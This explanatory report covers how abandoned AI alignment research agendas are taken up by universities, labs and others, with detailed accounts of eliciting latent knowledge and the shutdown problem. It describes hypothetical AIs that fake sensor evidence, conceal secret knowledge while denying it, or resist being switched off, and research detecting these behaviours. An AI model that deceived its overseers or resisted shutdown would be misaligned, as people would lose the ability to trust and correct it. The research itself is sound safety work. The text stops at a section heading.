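# Who adopts orphaned alignment agendas: academics, labs, independents or fellowship scholars

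## What an alignment agenda is and how it becomes orphaned

AI alignment research is the study of how to build AI systems that do what people intend, avoid harmful side effects and stay under human control. In its announcement *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) warns that methods that work on today's models may not hold up on more capable ones. Much of the work therefore concerns systems that nobody has built yet, and researchers disagree about which approaches deserve the effort. Organizations sometimes fund an approach for some years and then drop it. By then it may have produced papers, software, unfinished proofs and a few people who know why the obvious ideas fail. How much of that survives depends on who takes up the approach next.

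### What makes a set of papers an agenda

An alignment agenda is a line of research with a shared question, method and reason for thinking that it would make advanced AI safe. In debate, for example, the question is how people can supervise an AI on tasks they cannot judge unaided. The method is to have two AI systems argue while a weaker judge decides between them. The reason is a bet that, with strong enough debaters, true claims are easier to argue for convincingly than false ones, so the judge can get reliable answers from systems that know far more than it does. Without that reason, debate is a technique for making language models argue, which might have other uses but no particular bearing on safety.

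In practice, agendas have less distinct boundaries. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*, an annual map of the field, sorts about 800 links to papers, posts and organizations into some 70 agendas. Its *Methodology* page treats an agenda as an abstraction that spans many papers and organizations, which may be linked by similar methods, similar aims, or just a circle of collaborators around a leader. It puts Anthropic's "circuits" work, which traces the computations inside a network, at the coherent end of the range. At the other end is iterative alignment, the routine adjustment of a model's behavior through further training, which has no leader and which the people doing it hardly think of as an agenda.

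An agenda of that second sort is nearly impossible to orphan. Post-training teams at most AI companies do iterative alignment, more than 500 people by Arb Research's loose estimate, so other companies would still support it if one team closed. An agenda is orphaned when its main host organization has stopped supporting it, whether or not anyone else still works on it. The host employs the researchers and decides what they work on, but the money may come from elsewhere.

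### Who pays

The companies that train the most capable models, usually called frontier labs, pay their own alignment staff. Outside the labs, philanthropy funds much of the field, and much of that money comes from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) estimates that Coefficient Giving gave about $409 million to AI safety in 2025, and that Longview Philanthropy, the next largest funder, gave about $60 million. These figures are best guesses that cover policy and security work as well as alignment, and they count some money twice when one funder passes it to another, but the gap is too large for that to matter. In July 2026 a new alignment nonprofit called Resolution announced a single $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving (*Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*), which is roughly what all the other funders on Manifund's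 list gave in 2025 combined. A research direction that Coefficient Giving's staff do not favor therefore has far fewer places to seek funding.

Government funding tends to be combined with money from other sources. AISI launched a grant fund, the Alignment Project, in July 2025, and by the time it named its first 60 grantees the fund had £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Schmidt Sciences, a science foundation, are also backers. The fund gives up to £1 million to a project. Through it, OpenAI is helping to pay for university research, since the first recipients include economists at Yale and MIT and a Stanford group that studies how training algorithms settle on a solution.

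People without an institution apply for much smaller sums. The Long-Term Future Fund, for years a standard source of such grants, typically gave between $10,000 and $150,000. According to Manifund, it made 100 to 200 grants a year through 2024 but only 20 in 2025, and it closed in August 2026, when the Transformative AI Fund replaced it. BlueDot Impact, a training organization, has meanwhile started offering career grants of up to $200,000. A researcher who lost a post and applied to the Long-Term Future Fund in 2025 was therefore much less likely to get a grant than one who applied a year earlier.

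### Four ways of losing a host

Hosts withdraw for different reasons, and the reason affects what is left for anyone else to take up.

An organization may change strategy and stop supporting research it still admires. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) parted with its agent foundations team at the end of June 2024 because two of its senior figures had grown pessimistic that such work would yield much in the time available. Agent foundations is mathematical and philosophical work on what agents are, how they reason and when one can trust another. Such a departure is weak evidence about the quality of the research. It can also leave a whole group without salaries at once, while they still share working habits and open problems.

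Research is harder to follow after a company dissolves the team doing it, because the work may continue under another team's name and outsiders can't easily tell whether it has stopped. In May 2024, OpenAI broke up its Superalignment team, set up to find ways to control AI more capable than people, after both of the team's leaders resigned. Former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that some members who stayed moved to other teams where they could work on similar projects.

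Some agendas depend on one person's judgment about what to try next, and a departing leader can take the agenda along. At Apollo Research, an evaluation organization, Lee Sharkey led the interpretability team, which studied how neural networks compute their outputs. Apollo's *18-month update* (2024), published that December, includes plans to enlarge the team. By June 2025, Sharkey and two former Apollo colleagues were at the company Goodfire. *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) describes teams for scheming research, monitoring and governance, but none for interpretability. These dates do not show whether Sharkey's departure ended the work or Apollo's managers had already decided to end it, so this is only a tentative example of a leader taking an agenda along.

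Finally, a host may drop a method after poor results while the question behind it stays open. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues announced in *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research* that Google DeepMind's interpretability team would give sparse autoencoders (SAEs) a lower priority. An SAE is a network trained to rewrite a model's internal activity as a small number of active, more readable features. In DeepMind's tests, SAEs did worse than a much simpler technique at spotting harmful requests. The team stayed at DeepMind and turned to other problems, so there is no displaced group to hire. Someone new would have to take over the work, starting with a published case against the method.

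These reasons overlap. OpenAI's team lost its leaders before it was disbanded, and a manager who has lost faith in a method may call the decision to drop it a change of strategy. The most useful way to classify an orphaned agenda is by the event that ended its host's support, because that event determines whether people, a question or only some tools are left without a host.

### Continuation, uptake and extraction

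Adopters differ in how much they keep of the agenda the host dropped. In continuation, the same researchers pursue the same question under a new employer or funder. In uptake, new researchers take on the original question. In extraction, adopters take one method, subproblem or benchmark without pursuing the aim it was meant to serve.

An invented example shows how little the three may differ in writing. Suppose a nonprofit called Larkfield runs an agenda on unwatched behavior. Its question is whether people can tell, before they hand a task to an AI, that the AI will act the same way when nobody is checking. Its method is to give a model each task twice, once with obvious supervision and once with none, and compute a "drift score" from the difference. The reason for the work is that a lack of drift is some evidence that a model's good behavior will carry over to jobs too large for people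 to inspect. Larkfield closes the team in March. In November, a paper reports drift scores for twelve commercial coding assistants.

The paper is part of a continuation if two former Larkfield researchers wrote it from new jobs at a university to find out whether drift scores predict what the assistants do unsupervised. It is part of an uptake if a doctoral student who never met anyone from Larkfield wrote it to answer the same question. If engineers at a software company wrote it because customers complain when an assistant gives one answer in a demonstration and another in daily use, the company has extracted the score. The twelve assistants, the tasks and the table of results could be identical in all three cases, which differ only in who wrote the paper and why.

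The aim of the work matters more than who does it. If the software company hired both Larkfield researchers to apply their original method to customer complaints, the result would still be extraction. Work by one Larkfield veteran and five newcomers on the old question would be a continuation if the veteran set the direction and an uptake if the newcomers did.

A benchmark extracted from an orphaned agenda may do more good in its new use than in its original one. But people no longer judge its score by how well it helps answer the safety question. If Larkfield's score turned out to predict complaints well but unwatched behavior badly, its new owners would be content, and nobody would be looking for a better one.

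### A test for adoption

People in the field often say that a group has "picked up" an abandoned direction, which can mean anything from creating a new department to mentioning the direction in a footnote. To understand such a claim, readers need to know who is doing the work, which question they are working on, how it is funded, and whether it continues beyond one paper.

Author lists and affiliations usually answer the first of these, and that answer separates continuation from uptake. Identifying the question under study takes more reading. Introductions are a poor guide, since an author can easily open with a paragraph on catastrophic risk and then measure something unrelated. It is more useful to ask what result the authors would have regarded as failure. For the Larkfield researchers, it would be finding that drift scores do not predict unsupervised behavior, while for the software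 company it would be finding that complaints do not fall.

An agenda can continue after its method changes. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) replaced a technique from Sharkey's time at Apollo because it took too much computation and worked only within a narrow range of settings. Both techniques are meant to split a network's weights into simple parts, only a few of which matter for any given input.

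Funding shows how much the adopter has committed. A salaried team with a budget for several years is a larger commitment than a six-month grant, and some people work unpaid in the evenings. The purpose of the money also matters. An employer who gives a new recruit a month to finish an old paper is doing the recruit a courtesy, and has not yet adopted the agenda. Bushnaq and Braun noted that they had done most of their work on the 2025 paper while still at Apollo, so that paper alone would be weak evidence that Goodfire had adopted the agenda.

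Adoption therefore requires that the work last. A second substantial output from the same group on the same question is a reasonable minimum, though a funded team with a published plan can substitute while the work is new. In the Goodfire case, Sharkey's author page, *Lee Sharkey*, has a further post from May 2026 on interpreting the parameters of language models, which is much better evidence than the first paper. An adopter can also meet some criteria but not others. For example, a researcher who publishes steadily for two years without pay has adopted the agenda, but precariously.

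The test works better for confirming adoption than for ruling it out, because a run of papers is good evidence that someone adopted an agenda, while a lack of papers is much weaker evidence that nobody did. Arb Research's compilers concede in *Methodology* that they mostly capture legible work on legible problems, meaning problems whose importance and progress outsiders such as reviewers, managers or funders can easily judge. They add that leaving out a paper or a researcher is not strong evidence against its relevance. Two theorists may spend a year on a definition and publish nothing, and a lab may use a method every day without writing about it.

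### Orphaned in one place, active in another

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are the clearest example of a research direction that one organization dropped while others continued it. Arb Research listed 44 outputs under sparse coding, the heading that covers SAEs, for the year to the end of November 2025. Only one heading in the review has more, the catch-all for deliberate attacks on current models, with 57. Some of the 44 must predate DeepMind's decision in March, so the figure does not measure what happened after it. The ten outputs under agent foundations are better evidence of work continuing after a team leaves, because MIRI's team had left five months before the review's year began. Both counts are approximate. A commenter from AE Studio, a company whose research has its own heading in the review, reported that the titles listed for its three outputs did not match any real papers, although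 the links were correct.

Such splits are common because each organization decides for its own reasons. MIRI's decision rested on a forecast of how much time remains before AI becomes dangerous, so a researcher who expects more time can accept the rest of MIRI's reasoning and still continue the work. Smith and colleagues said explicitly that they did not think everyone should stop. They still saw a use for SAEs in, for instance, exploring mysterious model behavior, where no simple classifier can help because nobody yet knows what to look for. A university group may see a good thesis in a problem that a company cannot justify to its managers. When a host drops an agenda, that is always evidence about the host's priorities, but only sometimes about the agenda. If the agenda has several large hosts, as SAE research did, one host's exit orphans only the part it was working on, and the interesting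 question is what happened to that part.

Citations are a poor way to settle that question. Bushnaq and colleagues cite several papers on sparse dictionary learning, the family of methods that includes SAEs, to argue that the approach has conceptual and practical problems which their own method might avoid. Someone counting citations would take these as a sign of the older method's health. Authors also cite to give credit, supply a baseline for comparison, or satisfy a reviewer, none of which requires the months of work on the cited question that adoption takes.

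### The adopters and the departures

Five kinds of adopter have taken on orphaned work.

- Academic groups are professors, postdocs and students at universities, who need problems that yield publishable results.
- Frontier labs have the most computing power and direct access to the strongest models, and their managers choose research that competes with other uses of both.
- Independent researchers work outside any institution, usually on small grants that they must keep renewing.
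- Fellowship scholars are mostly newcomers on temporary programs such as MATS, where each joins a stream, a group that works on an agenda set by one or more mentors.
- New organizations can hire displaced researchers several at a time, as Resolution did when it drew its founding staff from AISI's alignment team and from Timaeus, a group that applies singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of learning in models such as neural networks.

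The departures below date from 2024 to 2026. Apollo's date is a range, from the last account of its interpretability plans to the first paper with Goodfire addresses. The dates for AISI and Timaeus come from the launch of Resolution, then called Sequent, which Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 461* on 15 June. AISI is a borderline entry because researchers left but the institute was still planning a second round of alignment grants for that summer.

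| Host | Agenda | Date of exit |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Superalignment, including weak-to-strong generalization (training a strong model on a weaker model's labels) | May 2024 |
| MIRI | Agent foundations | End of June 2024 |
| Apollo Research | Interpretability by parameter decomposition | Between December 2024 and June 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | Sparse autoencoders | March 2025 |
| UK AISI | Scalable oversight (supervising AI on tasks people cannot judge unaided), including debate | June 2026 |
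| Timaeus | Singular learning theory | June 2026 |

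## Academic groups and the need for publishable problems

Academics can spend years on an orphaned alignment problem only if it fits the way academic careers work. Universities otherwise seem well suited to adopting these problems, since they employ far more mathematicians, philosophers and computer scientists than the alignment field ever has, and a tenured professor can study almost anything. Two well-known alignment problems changed when academics took them up. The problem of getting an AI to report what it knows has mostly become research on lie detection, and the problem of building an AI that does not resist shutdown has become a question in decision theory.

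### What a university project has to get past

Doctoral students do much of the research in a university group, so their timetable matters. A student has about five or six years, needs an adviser who can tell promising ideas from hopeless ones, and wants a paper early enough to leave time for another topic if the first goes badly. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* contrasts biology and astrophysics, where a publishable result can take an entire six-year doctorate, with AI, where experiments are quick and competition is fierce. An AI student who spends two years on a definition will compete for jobs against people who published several papers in that time.

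The paper then has to satisfy reviewers, who are usually specialists in an existing field and have no stake in alignment. Machine-learning reviewers look for a method, a baseline and a measured improvement, while philosophy referees look for an argument that bears on an existing debate. A report that every proposed solution failed, each for a slightly different reason, would satisfy neither group, although an alignment nonprofit might find it valuable.

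Grant funding similarly favors projects whose early steps are already clear, because a panel has to judge from a proposal whether the applicants can do what they promise. American federal agencies also have limited interest in alignment research, according to Transformer.

Limited computing power narrows the choice further. According to Transformer, training a frontier model in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialized chips. Adam Gleave, who founded the safety research group FAR.AI, told the outlet that academic computer science "is not structured to support that". University groups therefore work mostly with open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The gap in access may be smaller than it looks from outside, since some company employees report having little more than academics do. But companies also pay better, with the average doctoral stipend in computer science at about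 a fifth of the median technical salary at OpenAI.

An alignment problem suits an academic group if someone outside alignment can see that it is interesting and check an answer within a year or two. Most alignment problems don't start out in that form, so someone has to rewrite them first.

### From the guarded diamond to lie detection

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting a model to report what it knows rather than what a human evaluator would believe. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) introduced the problem on behalf of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that Paul Christiano founded. In its main example, an AI runs a vault full of sensors and machinery and has to protect a diamond from thieves. The AI predicts what the camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, then picks a sequence whose predicted video looks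 good to people. Some sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow, and one of them might end with a fake diamond on the pedestal or a doctored camera feed. To predict that video correctly, the AI must in some sense have worked out what really happens to the diamond. ARC wanted a way to train the AI to report what really happens.

The obvious approach is to give the predictor an extra output, a "reporter", and train it on questions that people can answer with confidence. Two different kinds of reporter would answer all of these correctly. A direct translator converts the predictor's own representation of the vault into human terms. If the predictor tracks what is at each point in space, the translator finds the point where the diamond is and answers "inside the vault" or "out of the country". A human simulator uses only the video and the actions to predict what a person who saw them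 would conclude. Both give the same answers on cases that people understand, so nothing in the training data favors the honest translator. But if a thief makes the camera show the diamond still in place, the translator reports a theft and the simulator reports that all is well. Mistakes in the human labels even favor the simulator, because it reproduces them and so scores higher.

To test a proposed solution, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) has a "builder" suggest a training method and a "breaker" describe a conceivable world in which it fails. The breaker does not have to show that this world is likely. ARC's *ELK prize results* describes an entry, awarded an honorable mention, that considers two worlds with identical video, one with a safe diamond and one with a hacked camera. A human simulator must give the same answers in both, so the entrant proposed rewarding reporters whose answers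 respond to what is actually happening. ARC put much of its own effort into ontology identification, the problem that an AI's concepts may not match ours. A system that models the vault as photons and atoms may contain nothing that clearly corresponds to "diamond", leaving it unclear what a translator should look up.

Christiano and colleagues hoped for significant progress by the end of 2022, but by then the Alignment Research Center (ARC) had changed its approach. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes the new plan, which is to find the normal reason why the predicted video shows a diamond, such as light reflecting off a stable arrangement of atoms, and then check whether that reason still applies to each new prediction. If a robber swaps in a replica between two frames, the picture stays the same but the reason for it changes. The plan needs a precise account of what it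 means to explain a network's behavior, and ARC has worked on that ever since. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) sets out the more concrete goal it settled on that year, which is to predict a network's outputs from its structure better than one could by running it on random inputs. ARC's researchers achieved this for wide networks with random weights, as *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* explains, but such networks have not learned anything.

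ELK is not strictly an orphan. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) still refers readers to the 2021 report for an explanation of its broader agenda. Christiano returned as executive director in 2026, and in *Returning to ARC* he gives the organization about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its work obsolete. But ARC no longer works on the problem in its original form, and others have worked on it.

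Collin Burns, Haotian Ye, Dan Klein and Jacob Steinhardt, most of them at Berkeley, published *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* in 2022. They gave language models pairs of statements, one the negation of the other, and searched the models' internal activity for a direction that gives the two opposite truth values. If p⁺ and p⁻ are the probabilities that the method assigns to a statement and its negation, it minimizes (p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)². The first term pushes the two probabilities to add up to one, and the second rules out the trivial solution of making each one half. Since the method uses no human labels, it can't copy mistakes in them. Across six models and ten datasets, it was on average 4% more accurate than asking the model directly, and it stayed accurate when the prompt encouraged wrong answers.

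Criticism came within about a year. The philosophers Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann reported in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023) that this method and a related one failed to generalize in very basic ways. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind then proved that features with no connection to knowledge can satisfy the formula just as well. One example is a feature that tracks what a character in the text believes, which brings back the human simulator in another form.

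Alex Mallen, Madeline Brumley, Julia Kharchenko and Nora Belrose took on ARC's problem by name in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, published at the Conference on Language Modeling in 2024. The paper came out of EleutherAI, an open research group rather than a university, and EleutherAI's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* credits ARC with identifying the problem. They fine-tuned models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt and to answer correctly otherwise. They then trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, on prompts without Bob and tested them on prompts with Bob. They measured success by AUROC, a score for how well a classifier separates true from false, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The best probe recovered 89% of the gap in AUROC between truthful and untruthful contexts, and 75% on questions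 harder than those in its training. The test on harder questions is the closest to ARC's concern, because it measures whether honesty learned on easy questions carries over to difficult ones.

Researchers have since made the hidden knowledge more realistic. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues trained models to act on a secret while denying it. One model wrote replies that suited a female user but claimed not to know the user's gender. In the most effective techniques, the researchers wrote the opening words of an answer and let the model finish it, without examining the model's internals. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) uses Chinese models that already misstate facts on censored topics, so researchers don't have to train a secret into them. It compares probes with asking a model whether its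 last answer contained inaccuracies. In its tests on three more capable models, honesty scores started below 30%, and both elicitation techniques tried on those models raised the scores notably.

Detection still varies greatly between models. *The Geometry of Lies* (November 2026) describes a detector that scores 0.94 out of 1 at one layer of a Llama model but 0.53 at the same layer of a Qwen model, a drop that testing only on Llama would have missed. Another of its detectors, which reads a later layer, scored 0.70 on Qwen.

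All of these tests need someone who already knows the right answer. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) counts a reply as a lie if the researchers told the model to deceive and it then got wrong a statement that it otherwise gets right. The careful design also tests whether a detector trained on such lies can catch other types, such as a model denying that it knows the answer to a question from a user with harmful intent. But nobody can apply that definition to a vault when no one suspects that its camera is showing a false picture. The vault's predictor also doesn't need to be lying, because it only predicts video, so a perfect detector of deceptive intent might find nothing wrong while the diamond was being stolen. Christiano and colleagues deliberately framed their questions around facts in the outside world instead of the AI's intentions.

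ARC had also warned that small-scale tests could be too easy. It wrote that there was little reason to expect the human simulator to be easier to learn than the translator in its own suggested toy worlds, so straightforward training should work there. The same is probably true of Bob's errors. Language models also learn their concepts from human writing, so ordinary factual questions barely test ontology identification. A method that recovers 75% of a gap is enough for a good paper, but ARC's breaker would need only one of the remaining failures to reject it.

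The academic work closest to the original problem is theoretical. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), Friedl (London School of Economics), Ward and colleagues restate ELK using causal influence diagrams, which are graphs that show how variables affect each other, what an agent can observe and what earns it reward. They call an agent's answer about a variable honest if no other value is more probable under the agent's own model of the world, given what it observes, and truthful if it matches the variable's actual value. Honest and truthful answers are the same for agents that are capable and well-informed enough, which suggests that developers could simply reward truthful answers.

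Their main theorem shows why that might not work. Suppose the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some in other conditions. A training method that does not distinguish between agents that perform optimally in training may then produce one that simulates the evaluator. If the evaluator does make mistakes in training, and the agent can learn their pattern, then every fully capable agent is such a simulator. The theorem does not rule out methods that inspect the agent's internals, and in the first case it does not establish how often training would go wrong. It is largely ARC's informal argument with exact conditions, in a form that a specialist in causal models can check. Friedl and colleagues assume that the developers and the agent share one set of variables, which sets aside ontology mismatch, a problem on which ARC had spent much of its effort.

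### The shutdown problem becomes a puzzle about preferences

The shutdown problem has lost less of its original content in moving to academic groups. Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stuart Armstrong posed it in *Corrigibility* (2015), a MIRI paper with a co-author at Oxford. An AI with almost any goal has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it cannot pursue the goal afterwards. In the paper, the AI has a normal utility function, U_N, and another, U_S, that rewards shutting down, and people can press a button to switch it from U_N to U_S. The AI will try to stop people from pressing the button if it expects to do better under U_N, and will press the button itself if it expects to do better under U_S.

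One attempted repair gives the AI a bonus when someone presses the button. The bonus equals the utility the AI could have expected under U_N without a press, minus what it expects under U_S with one. A press then leaves the AI no worse off, so it has no reason to use resources to prevent one. But the bonus also gives every action the same value it would have if nobody could ever press the button, so the AI has no reason to keep the wiring intact or to put working buttons on machines it builds. Soares and co-authors found no proposal that met all their requirements.

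A decision theorist would recognize this as a question about what preferences an agent can have. Elliott Thornley, a philosopher then at Oxford, wrote it up for that audience in *The Shutdown Problem* (*Philosophical Studies*, 2024). He proved that agents whose preferences meet some innocent-looking conditions will often try to prevent or cause the pressing of the shutdown button, even when they must sacrifice something they value, and that more patient agents will sacrifice more to do so. Such theorems help designers see which assumptions they might have to drop.

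Thornley's proposal drops completeness, the assumption that an agent faced with any two outcomes either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. Suppose an agent could earn five coins before an early shutdown or five coins over a longer run. Adding a sixth coin to the early option would make an exactly indifferent agent prefer it, but an agent that lacked a preference would still lack one. Thornley wants to train agents to have preferences only between outcomes in which they run for the same length of time. Such an agent can still be useful, since it would prefer six coins to five when both runs are the same length.

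The agent should also not interfere with the shutdown button. A device that costs one coin and cuts the chance of an early shutdown from 50% to 1% would leave the agent one coin poorer whether the run is short or long. Thornley adds a rule for such gambles, under which the agent rejects any option that leaves it worse off at every possible run length. The agent therefore declines the device, without placing any value on obedience.

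*Why Not Subagents?* (2023), by John Wentworth and David Lorell, raised an objection to incomplete preferences in general. An agent with no preference between A and B might trade A for B, and later trade B for a slightly worse version of A. It would end up worse off without ever acting against a preference. A capable agent would foresee this and could commit to a policy that avoids the loss. Wentworth and Lorell argued that an agent that does this thoroughly will end up behaving as if its preferences were complete. If they are right, training would create a gap in the agent's preferences that the agent has a reason to close, and afterwards it might care about the button again. Sami Petersen answered the same year with a formal choice rule that avoids such losses and keeps the gap. A capable agent could therefore keep its preferences incomplete, but training might still produce one that doesn't.

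Thornley and four co-authors began testing the idea in *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice* (2024). They used reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by rewarding what it does, on small grids with coins to collect and a button that delays the end of the run. Their reward function gives a smaller reward for a run length the more often the agent has already chosen it, which encourages the agent to vary its choice. Agents trained with an ordinary reward function settled on the length that earned more reward. Those trained with the new one chose between lengths more or less at random and still collected coins effectively. The experiment has a baseline and two scores, a design that reviewers in the field would easily recognize. But it is far from showing that the method would make a large model safe, because a model could learn to vary its choices in training and still have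 a preference about shutdown that shows up elsewhere.

This meets the test for adoption, since a new researcher has pursued MIRI's question through several papers. Thornley was already working on it before MIRI parted with its agent foundations team in 2024, and the papers on ELK appeared while ARC was still active. In both cases, the academics seem to have responded to a published problem they could start on, whether or not the organization behind it was about to stop working on it.

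### Paying for the translation

Philosophers happened to find the shutdown problem interesting, and the Alignment Project tries to create such matches between problems and disciplines deliberately. UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* divides the fund's agenda into questions for particular disciplines and advises readers to go straight to their own. A theorist who had never read an alignment paper could find part of the agenda presented as a problem in a familiar field. The launch announcement, *The Alignment Project by UK AISI*, says the institute deliberately chose areas it thought the AI safety community was underrating. Many of the questions concern scalable oversight and debate because AISI's teams and their collaborators had worked on those most.

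More than 800 applications arrived from 466 institutions in 42 countries. UK AISI assessed them for relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and team capability, and shortlisted 101. Its staff then helped those applicants improve their budgets, plans and explanations of how the research would make AI safer. Expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full proposals. Sixty projects won funding, or about one application in 13. The fund's £27 million averages about £450,000 per project, and the smallest grants were £50,000.

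The help with proposals may matter as much as the money. An economist with a good theorem may not know which assumptions about AI are realistic, and a conference reviewer is unlikely to tell them. The fund also offers grantees cloud computing and regular contact with an alignment researcher, which partly addresses the shortages of equipment and informed advice that keep academics out of alignment research.

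OpenAI's contribution is about a fifth of the total. According to OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, the money doesn't influence selection and lets AISI fund more of the projects it had already vetted. The company argues that labs have no comparative advantage in many useful kinds of inquiry, and that someone should support research that would still matter if today's dominant methods fail to scale. Much of the research that labs drop fits this description.

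The awardees have weaker ties to older agendas than the list of questions does. AISI's announcement describes three projects. The Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute (Amii, 2026) describes two more, each with $165,000 for one year and an option to extend for another. The ELLIS Institute in Tübingen (2026) describes one that will support five full-time researchers for two years.

| Project | Field | Link to an older alignment agenda |
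|---|---|---|
| Scientist AI (LawZero, a nonprofit) | Machine learning | Continues the founder Yoshua Bengio's own agenda; one component checks another's hypotheses, much as in scalable oversight |
| Incentives and memory design (Bergemann, Morris and colleagues) | Economics | None apparent |
| Predictable training (Silverstein and Ganguli) | Physics and optimization | None apparent; tests a training method that Silverstein helped to develop |
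| Emergent misalignment (Kong) | Statistics | Takes up familiar alignment problems, such as reward hacking, with a statistical method |
| Rare failures (Jiang) | Statistics | Overlaps with ARC's work on unlikely outputs |
| Models that notice tests (Abdelnabi, Andriushchenko and Geiping) | Machine learning | Works on a current problem in AI safety |

These are six of 60 projects, and press offices tend to pick ones that are easy to explain, so the proportions may not hold for the rest. Still, none of the six clearly takes over an agenda that its host had dropped. Bei Jiang's project is the closest in subject, because ARC also worked on estimating the chance of very rare outputs, as the talk *Low probability estimation* recounts, before it turned to simpler networks. But Jiang plans to borrow tools from other fields that study rare events, and Amii's description does not mention ARC, so Jiang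 may have arrived at the problem independently.

The fund's future is uncertain. In February 2026 the UK government promised a second round that summer, in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. A later notice on UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* says that a similar program is unlikely in 2026, though the institute expects to run other academic grants. It gives no reason. Some of AISI's alignment researchers had left for Resolution in June, which may have made it harder to give grantees the expert support the fund promises, but any link is a guess. The timing is awkward for universities. The grants to the ELLIS and Amii researchers last one or two years, much less than a doctorate, so a professor who has just moved into alignment will soon need another funder.

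### What the original question loses and gains

Some alignment researchers doubt that such work is worth much, because people trying to solve another field's problem will rarely solve an alignment problem by accident. The research on ELK gives this view some support. Most of the experimental papers are competent and useful to a lab that wants to catch a model hiding something. But few would help in the situation that made ARC think the problem was hard, where the model's concepts are foreign to us and nobody can check its answers.

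Many also think that academia is too slow. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier "is like three years in the rest of the world". Jacob Hilton of ARC observed that someone who expects human-level AI within two years may feel there is no time for writing papers. These are objections to delay and do not show that academic review distorts research. In 2023, David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, listed the explanations that safety researchers outside academia had given for not publishing in the usual venues. They said that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, that they did not know how to write such papers, or that they were busy and nobody wanted to, but not that they feared being drawn away from their research questions.

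Academics reply that the field's isolation leads to avoidable mistakes. Researchers in natural language processing complain that newcomers to interpretability keep rediscovering methods NLP already has. Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, also quotes a team that sees an ongoing risk of groupthink in research on scheming, because a small set of overlapping authors writes most of the papers. Levinstein and Herrmann's work on truth probes, which found a serious flaw in one method, is the sort of outside check these critics want. But Farquhar's team, which found an equally serious flaw in the same method, works inside a frontier lab. In both cases, the people who found the flaw knew the subject and wanted to find it. Ordinary peer review might have missed both flaws. Reviewers are unpaid, and so many overworked ones now have ChatGPT do their reviews that a major machine-learning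 conference has extended its ethics statement to condemn the practice.

The case for borrowing tools from other fields is stronger. Thornley's theorems and Friedl's diagrams both made an informal worry precise enough for others to attack. Other borrowed tools have been tested less. For example, *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) cites work on the concealed information test, which examiners use to check whether a suspect recognizes details of a crime that only someone involved would know.

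How much of the original question researchers keep also depends on their discipline. Machine learning rewards better average performance, and work on ELK in that field came to measure averages. Cryptographers and complexity theorists routinely assume an adversary and ask for a guarantee, which is close to what ARC's builder and breaker do. Two of the advisers to The Alignment Project, Shafi Goldwasser and Andrea Lincoln, come from theoretical computer science, and both defend provable guarantees on those grounds. Other researchers in that field might keep more of ELK than the probing papers have, if someone can state ontology identification precisely enough for them to start work on it.

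## Frontier labs and methods that fit their models

Frontier labs take up alignment research mainly when they can use it on the models they are building. A lab researcher needs a problem that will show results before the company moves on to another model, whereas a philosopher needs one that referees find interesting. Weak-to-strong generalization and debate both started at OpenAI and later lost their place there. Weak-to-strong generalization moved easily to another lab because it includes a way to score results and can be run on any two models. Debate has depended much more on one of its inventors, Geoffrey Irving.

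### What a lab can use

A lab is more likely to adopt a method if researchers can test it on a current model and add it to the existing training process. It also helps if results arrive within a few months and give the company evidence that a new model is safe to release. OpenAI's job advertisement *Researcher, Alignment Oversight* describes projects that typically last three to six months and are "aimed at directly improving future model behavior". The team also studies longer-term questions about how people can supervise and correct more intelligent systems, but it expects its researchers to work on deployment too.

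*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, 2025) describes one product of this approach, a model that reviews every pull request (a proposed change to shared code) inside OpenAI. More than 80% of developers' reactions to it are positive, and it does much better when it has access to the whole code repository instead of only the changed lines. This form of scalable oversight is immediately useful because AI now writes code faster than people can check it. But the same Codex model writes and reviews the code, so it may miss its own mistakes, and developers' approval is weak evidence that it would catch deliberate sabotage.

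Model releases also give labs a place to publish safety research. According to the *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*, OpenAI's system cards, the documents that accompany its new models, run to about 60 pages and contain much of its public safety work. A test that produces a number for each model fits into such a document more easily than a conjecture about how ideal agents reason, however important the conjecture may be.

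A method that fits a lab's models can still lose the lab's support. Google DeepMind gave sparse autoencoders lower priority when a simpler method beat them at a practical task, even though they ran on current models. A lab can also stop supporting a whole team whose methods suit it well, as OpenAI did.

### The rise and fall of Superalignment

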